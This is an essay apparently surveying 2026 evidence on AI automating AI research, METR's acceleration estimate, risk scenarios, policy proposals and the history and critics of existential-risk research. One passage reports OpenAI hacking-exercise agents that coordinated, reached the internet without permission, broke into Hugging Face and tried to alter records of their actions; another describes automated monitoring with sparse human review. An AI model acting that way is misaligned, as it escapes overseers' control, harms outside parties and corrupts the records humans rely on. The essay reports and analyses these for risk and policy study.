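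*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and separate Claude graders rated the AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February, where leading means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached full autonomy.

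Claude therefore both did the work and graded it. If the graders are always a little generous, the estimated level is too high, but the steep rise may still be real. The share of work also doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. If the 26% took no time and everything else continued at its old pace, research would go only about 1.35 times faster. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because supervising it takes time.

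According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. "Routinely" could cover a wide range of success rates, and the difference matters for whole projects. If a project has five such tasks and failures are independent, a 95% success rate on each task gives a 77% chance of finishing the project without help, and a 70% rate gives 17%.

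The paper's other examples are mixed. An automated system produced research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be laxer. GPT-6 failed some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But the length of task that AI can handle has doubled about every three months since 2024, compared with every seven months before. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could complete projects that take a person several months.

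### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speed-up in AI research at Anthropic. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models.

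The paper's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI built to put many benchmarks on one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice", but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

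METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was more confident in ruling out one rival explanation, that Anthropic had increased its training compute faster. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Much of this evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is a weaker guide to messier work. The result also depends on the scale, as with Hutter's chess scores. Progress has accelerated less than the scores suggest if a point near the top of the index represents a smaller gain in ability than a point lower down, and more if it represents a larger gain.

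Outsiders can't check how METR weighed the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and say where they depended on the removed evidence. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

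The dispute over Anthropic's own earlier estimate shows how much the wording of such claims can matter. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put the speed-up just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Measurements this rough cannot distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a safety rule that depends on the difference needs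 a wide margin.

### Nearer automation and faster progress

Even a true doubling of the pace of progress would fall well short of the explosion Chan and colleagues define, since two years of progress would still take one year. They say the gains from automation are not yet large enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power, though newer systems are probably approaching that point.

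The evidence from 2026 is good support for the view that full automation of AI research is nearer than most people thought, but much weaker support for the view that progress would then keep accelerating. The estimates Tom Davidson published with Eth and with Houlden start from the point when AI has taken over the research. He puts the chance that at least three years of progress would then fit into one at about 60%. If the chance of full automation by 2030 rose from 30% to 60% (both invented figures), the chance of automation followed by such a burst would double from 18% to 36%. Davidson's 60% estimate would stay the same, and neither company's reports about research tasks give much reason to change it.

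AI systems now do a growing share of the intellectual work of designing machines, an ability Good's argument depended on, and they seem to be speeding that work up. This partly answers a complaint that a sceptic could still make in December 2025, that the intelligence explosion had gone sixty years without validation. The rest of the complaint still stands, because nobody has observed a self-sustaining loop or shown that the gains stay large from one generation to the next, which was the step Good never defended. METR's result covers about a year at one company, and one would also expect a single doubling of speed from a very useful tool whose benefits then level off.

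The sceptical case that deserves most attention now is that people and organisations change slowly even when a technology improves quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its effects on the economy to take decades for this reason, and they doubt forecasts of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

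This is a strong objection to forecasts that the whole economy will change within months of a laboratory breakthrough. A hospital has to retrain staff and satisfy regulators before it can use even a very capable new system. The objection is weaker against dangers that do not depend on such adoption. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day the model is ready, and criminals can use AI to attack a power grid even if the grid's operators have not reorganised to use it themselves.

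Experts who met at a CSET workshop also disagreed about how automation would develop. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* discusses the assumptions behind their views and suggests indicators to track. These assumptions matter because the same number can support opposite forecasts. If research consists mostly of tasks like those Claude already leads, 26% is a quarter of the way to full automation, but if progress depends on a few decisions about what to try next, 26% could become 90% with little effect on progress. CSET found that recent transparency laws do not focus on indicators of this kind, so they do not help much.

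### Three risks and a longer list

Chan and colleagues describe three ways an intelligence explosion could lead to disaster. One is that dangers might arrive faster than defences. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person individually. They expect less of a mismatch in computer security, where attack and defence can both move at the speed of AI.

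Another danger is loss of control. People who no longer do the research may lose the skill to notice problems in it, and a misaligned system could corrupt the training of its successors. In the paper's main example, OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate hacking exercises. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to alter the records of their actions. The incident is good evidence that capable agents can escape a poorly secured test, but not that these agents would have resisted a determined effort to stop them.

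Oversight at Anthropic already depends heavily on machines. IT之家 reports that in August the company's agents made more than a billion decisions, of which an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. This may be a sensible use of scarce human attention, but it makes human oversight depend on how well the system picks those 50.

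The third danger concerns power. A country or company might turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might strike first. Governments that no longer needed officials and soldiers would also find it easier to seize power at home.

Chan and his co-authors mention human extinction as the extreme result of losing control, but they don't explain how it would happen and instead cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. Seven of the 22 also signed the latter, so the new paper adds much more to the evidence about speed than to the case that AI would kill everyone.

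Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought had taken a broader view in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They reject the idea that everything depends on alignment, with people either losing control of AI or using it to solve all their other problems. In their main thought experiment, the technology and events of 1925 to 2025 arrive ten times faster. The Manhattan Project starts three months before Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, with 20 minutes for President Kennedy to decide how to answer the Soviet leader. Technology would speed up in this way without people thinking any faster.

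They argue that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely even if AI never accelerates its own development. They estimate that software gains and extra chips together increase the research AI can do about 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. Such a decade would need roughly 600 times as much research effort by its end, by their estimate, which they raise to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments. Their cautious scenario still gives a ten-million-fold increase, even though it assumes no software feedback loop and no larger training runs once AI matches human researchers.

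The margin is large, but it concerns average progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a century's worth of progress could come mostly from fields such as mathematics and computer science, where research needs few physical experiments. That makes their forecast easier to fulfil and less frightening, because a century of progress in mathematics would not by itself produce large numbers of armed drones.

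The dangers they list include engineered diseases, swarms of insect-sized drones, races to seize resources in space, and serious mistakes about whether AI systems can suffer. They doubt that today's nuclear arsenals could cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but think a vastly larger industrial base could build arsenals that would. Some of the dangers get worse if alignment succeeds. A dictator now needs soldiers, who might refuse an order, but an automated army that reliably did what its commander intended would remove that check. If such a regime could never fall, it would be an existential catastrophe.

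Each added danger raises the total risk, even if it is unlikely. Ten independent dangers with a 2% chance each would give about an 18% chance that at least one occurs. But MacAskill and Moorhouse don't give probabilities for most of the dangers they list, and those dangers aren't independent, since one good institution might reduce several of them and one war might set off several others.

### What governments could do first

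Chan and colleagues sort their proposals into three groups:

- **Visibility.** Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between staff and computing power. Independent auditors could work inside the companies, as resident inspectors do at American nuclear power stations.
- **Steering and constraint.** Governments could make further development conditional on safety measures, limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, require some automated research to run on isolated networks, and prepare ways to pause it. They could also develop tools for verifying international agreements.
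- **Adaptation.** Governments would write emergency plans, build defences against engineered disease, and make sure that the AI systems they use follow the law.

The case for visibility holds even for sceptics of an intelligence explosion, who need the data as much as anyone. Confidential reports to a regulator could include the kind of evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment, without revealing it to competitors. Adaptation is also useful if progress is slower, and Narayanan and Kapoor make society's resilience their main policy recommendation.

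Constraints are harder to justify on present evidence, because they delay benefits as well as dangers. Chan and his co-authors also warn that a government could misuse them to slow every company except a favourite. They do not say what level of automation should trigger a limit, or how strict it should be. According to Stan, OpenAI recently paused the training of its most capable models on its own after the Hugging Face incident, but this does not show that its rivals would do the same.

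MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some questions are better settled early, because countries may agree to share power while none of them knows which will come out ahead, but a clear winner would have little reason to sign. On the supplement's figures, governments would also have little time to pass new laws. If a government started only when AI took over the research and needed 18 months to pass and enforce a law, progress would already be more than ten times as fast as today when the law took effect.

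## Research centres, funders and journals

Hardly anyone had the job of checking the argument when Good wrote his paper, but by 2026 researchers at several institutes were doing it full-time. A small circle of people founded most of these institutes, and a few donors paid for much of their growth, so agreement among the institutes' researchers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

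### The first centres

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, although Beard and Torres give the date as 2005. They describe him as one of a group of transhumanists who thought the Singularity would be good and wanted to help bring it about. The institute has always depended on donations, later including some from effective altruists. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2013 and spent years on the mathematics of alignment. It now campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, which is almost the reverse of its original aim.

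Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, with three years of funding from the entrepreneur James Martin. Sandberg (2024) gives an insider's history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. At first the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on less relevant work to pay the bills. The European Union funded their first big project, on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became a core research subject partly by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*.

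Between 2005 and 2016, about 60% of the institute's money came from Martin's school at Oxford and 20% from private donors. The other 20% came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that worried about the whole industry relying on the same flawed catastrophe models. The institute received much larger sums after the success of *Superintelligence*. The largest was a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018, about three times what the earlier sources had given in total. The institute grew to around 40 staff.

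The institute never spent a large part of that grant, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to handle new appointments and then, in 2020, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg blames bureaucracy. One administrator invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number needed to get one small, already approved grant into the institute's account. The faculty declined to renew the remaining contracts in late 2023, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. This account is the institute's, though according to The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate but his institute couldn't survive*, Sandberg admitted that the institute might have needed to work harder at its relations with the faculty.

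Three other groups started within a few years of one another:

- **The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute** is a small American think tank that Seth Baum, who reviewed the 2008 volume, co-founded in 2011. It lives on grants and donations. Baum has tried to connect the field with ordinary risk analysis and environmental science.
- **The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk** at Cambridge dates from 2012. Its founders were Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who also gave it money. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator at the Oxford institute, became its first executive director. It studies volcanoes, climate and disease as well as AI, and in 2025 its researchers published a review of the whole field for a United Nations agency.
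- **The Future of Life Institute**, which Tallinn, the physicist Max Tegmark and others founded in 2014, is more a campaigner and grant-maker than a research centre. It distributed Elon Musk's $10 million, organised influential AI conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017, and called for the six-month pause in 2023.

### Where the Oxford work went

Allan Dafoe started a programme on AI governance at the Oxford institute in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021, before the institute closed, the team left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Tadepalli wrote his 2026 paper on efficiency and capability there.

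Bostrom later set up a small non-profit, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, and Sandberg moved to the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. Toby Ord published his analysis of growth without an asymptote with Forethought, the Oxford non-profit where Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson work. In its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute said, fairly in the case of AI, that AI companies, government agencies and non-profits now pursued topics that had once survived "at the margins of a single philosophy department".

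The closure therefore did little visible harm to research on the intelligence explosion, but it moved more of that research out of universities. The Oxford institute had paid for doctoral students in law, engineering, medicine and zoology, whose supervisors had no stake in the institute's conclusions. An independent non-profit can hire faster but has fewer such outsiders nearby. The Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy, which published the September 2026 paper, is a partial exception. Several of that paper's authors hold university posts, including Hilary Greaves, who established Oxford's Global Priorities Institute in 2018.

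### From journals to institute reports

The outlets changed along with the employers. The table gives an example of each kind, in rough order of date.

| Outlet | Example | Review it usually implies |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist journal | Bostrom's list of risks, 2002 | Referees from a small community, many of whom share the author's outlook |
| Edited volume | Yudkowsky's chapter, 2008 | Editors choose and revise the chapters, and outside readers mostly judge the book as a whole |
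| Philosophy journal | Chalmers, 2010 | Specialists check the reasoning but seldom the technical forecasts |
| Risk, policy or futures journal | Bostrom on existential risk as a global priority, 2013 | Referees from several disciplines, who may know little about AI |
| General science journal | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues in *Science*, 2024 | Demanding editors and referees, though a policy article has few results to check |
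| Preprint on arXiv | Whitfill and Wu, 2025 | Moderators screen for subject and form, and nobody referees |
| Institute report | Chan and colleagues, 2026 | Whatever comments the institute asks for |

The order is approximate. Good's paper appeared in an edited annual in 1965, and Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis appeared in a philosophy journal in 2024.

The shift happened partly because funding changed. The early Oxford researchers had to produce work that other academics would recognise, and according to Sandberg they published 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007. Unrestricted donations later removed that pressure. Slow refereeing also contributed. It often takes many months, and if the length of task that AI can handle doubles every three months, a paper about AI's abilities may be out of date before it appears.

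How much the lack of peer review harms the field depends on the paper. Thorstad's mistaken claim that an automated laboratory must slow down as ideas get harder to find appeared in a blog post but not in his refereed article, which suggests that journal standards can help. But his refereed article on the value of reducing risk misstates one of its own results by a factor of ten. Readers can check an unrefereed equation for themselves, but neither they nor a journal's referees could check the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

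When research is published by institutes instead of journals, the loss of published disagreement may matter more than the loss of refereeing. The journal that published Chalmers's paper printed 26 responses and then his reply, so readers could see which objections he had answered. Institutes seldom publish criticism of their own work. Carlsmith's report was an exception, since his reviewers' comments and their very different probability estimates are public.

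### Counting the literature

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, made the first systematic count of the field's publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437 documents.

They then linked documents that cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less if many other documents cite it too. If 100 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, it adds only a hundredth of a point to the link between any two of them, while a work that only those two cite adds half a point. Software sorted the linked documents into clusters, and the researchers discarded those in which "existential risk" meant something else, such as the danger an illness poses to one person. They kept ten clusters, containing 1,105 documents. Four cover AI, pandemics,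 climate change and new biotechnology. Three are about coping with catastrophe through governance, risk management, or resilience and food supplies. The other three contain the field's founding texts, work on transhumanism, and work on how to reason about risk.

The literature on existential and global catastrophic risk grew from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. Around a quarter of each year's publications focus on AI, which was only about 40 documents in 2023, and climate change is close behind.

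These clusters show what people read rather than what they believe, so Müller and Cannon's attack on Bostrom is in the AI cluster with the work it criticises. There is no cluster for nuclear war, probably because its researchers began decades before anyone coined the field's terms and still seldom use them. AI's large share therefore partly reflects vocabulary, and doesn't show that scholars in general consider AI more dangerous than nuclear war.

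Jehn and colleagues found that authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, used the Scopus database and found a similar share, 65%, with about 1% coming from Africa. The two studies are not entirely independent, because Sundaram worked on both. About three-quarters of the authors are men, judging by first names, as are the ten most prolific. Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after a disaster, have published the most. A small group of authors dominates only the clusters on foundations and food security, while authorship in the AI cluster is more widely spread.

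The method misses a lot of relevant work. It can't find Good's or Vinge's writing, which predates the search terms. It also misses most discussion on blogs and web forums, and an earlier study found that only a small fraction of AI alignment research appears in traditional academic outlets. About half of the 3,437 documents dropped out because they shared too few references with the rest, or because OpenAlex had their references wrong. These included Carlsmith's report and Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk, and the researchers had to pick out such works by hand. The search also predates nearly all the growth models and company data of 2025 and 2026. The count is therefore a good guide to who uses the field's language but not to how much work exists on the intelligence explosion.

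### Three waves

Beard and Torres divide the history of the field up to 2020 into three waves. The waves overlap, and many researchers have belonged to more than one.

Bostrom's 2002 paper began the first wave of existential risk research. Researchers in this wave hoped for a posthuman future and studied whatever might prevent it, usually one danger at a time. The second wave came with effective altruism after 2009. Effective altruists choose causes by how important, neglected and tractable they are. Many put AI near the top, whether or not they thought it the most likely catastrophe, because so few people were working on it that one more might make a real difference. By that reasoning, AI should have lost some of its priority as people and money arrived, unless the danger grew at least as fast.

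The third wave draws on disaster research, which separates a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it. In a volcanic disaster, the eruption is the hazard, the failure of farming is the vulnerability, and the dimmed sunlight that connects them is the exposure. A similar analysis of an AI cyberattack would examine the power grid's weak software and internet connections as closely as the AI. In 2018 Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre proposed asking which critical system a catastrophe would break, how the damage would spread round the world, and why people would fail to stop it. Kasirzadeh's scenario of accumulating harms fits this approach well.

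The intelligence explosion fits it less well, since it is a sudden danger with one main cause. The lawyer and researcher Karin Kuhlemann calls such dangers "sexy" risks because they are tidy to study, arrive abruptly and appeal to people's pride in human ingenuity, unlike soil erosion. This may explain why researchers like the subject, but a danger with this appeal can still be real. In 2026 Chan and colleagues returned to the sudden scenario with better data than the first wave had, so the waves don't show steady progress away from such ideas. The boundaries between waves are also uncertain, as Sundaram and Mani follow the same scheme but put Bostrom in the second wave.

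### *Democratising Risk* and its critics

The best-known criticism of the field came from two of its own researchers, Carla Zoe Cremer at the Oxford institute and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre, who released *Democratising Risk* in 2021. In the later version (Cremer and Kemp 2024), they argue that the field is dominated by a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism, the view that we should often choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. They think few people hold all three views. Even among philosophers, fewer than a quarter in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism.

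Cremer and Kemp object that the field's definitions contain these values. Bostrom, for example, counts a permanent halt in technological progress as an existential catastrophe. Ord tried to be more neutral by defining existential risk as a threat to humanity's "potential" and leaving people to decide, once they were safe, what that potential was. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to something without first deciding what it is. They would study what could kill people separately from which futures are worth having.

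Cremer and Kemp also criticise the field's membership and funding. Most of its researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and the rich donors who support them often advise them too. Cremer and Kemp think this narrow group has taken risks on everyone's behalf, for example by recommending research on safe advanced AI instead of recommending against building advanced AI. They suspect the group assumes, without examining the idea, that nobody can stop a technology, but they point out that a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed research on the military use of weather. They also fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, as the United States used nuclear weapons to justify new levels of secrecy.

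The objection to the definitions is right, but it only slightly weakens the case that AI might kill everyone. Cremer and Kemp agree that many moral views give reasons to prevent extinction. The definitions matter much more for outcomes in which people survive. Someone who doesn't care about technological maturity may not consider a permanent ban on superintelligence a catastrophe, and the same doubt applies to the milder forms of gradual disempowerment.

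The complaint about technology is weaker than it was in 2021. The Future of Life Institute has since called for a pause and MIRI for a halt, and Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to limit automated AI research. These proposals also make the fear of emergency powers more relevant, because somebody would have to enforce the limits.

The evidence on how funding shaped the debate is mixed. Bostrom's early papers, Yudkowsky's chapter and *Superintelligence* all came before Open Philanthropy's large grants to Oxford, so those grants can't explain the origin of the arguments. They do help to explain which arguments spread and whose students found jobs. A donor can have this effect without dictating conclusions, by hiring or funding people who already agree with it. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, employed Carlsmith when he wrote his report, and Jehn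 also acknowledges its support.

Critics have also worked at these institutions. Thorstad developed his objections to Bostrom's value argument at the Global Priorities Institute, which effective altruists supported, and Cremer and Kemp both had jobs at the field's main centres. But Beard and Torres suspect that some researchers have kept quiet because they feared the field would lose funding. Any such silence can't be measured, which is another reason to be careful about treating a shortage of published objections as agreement.

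Other critics attack the field's ideology more broadly. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, links speculation about AI with science fiction, religious longing and the interests of technology companies. This may accurately describe where some of the ideas came from. Grba also objects to Bostrom directly, seeing no reason to believe that software with a fixed goal would make domination its ultimate purpose. But Bostrom's argument treats power as a means, so an objection to it has to address instrumental convergence, as Gallow's does.

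Cremer and Kemp are more careful, and accept that an unrepresentative view may still be correct. Their criticism matters most where readers have to take a judgement on trust. If a hundred researchers who read the same books and depend on the same donor put the risk from AI at 10%, their agreement may be little better evidence than a few independent opinions. But only measurement can settle whether ideas get harder to find faster than automated researchers can find them, and a more diverse field or a public vote wouldn't change the answer. Cremer and Kemp's case for involving the public is strong when the question is how much risk of extinction to accept in exchange for faster medical progress, because experts on AI have no special authority over what other people's lives are worth risking for.
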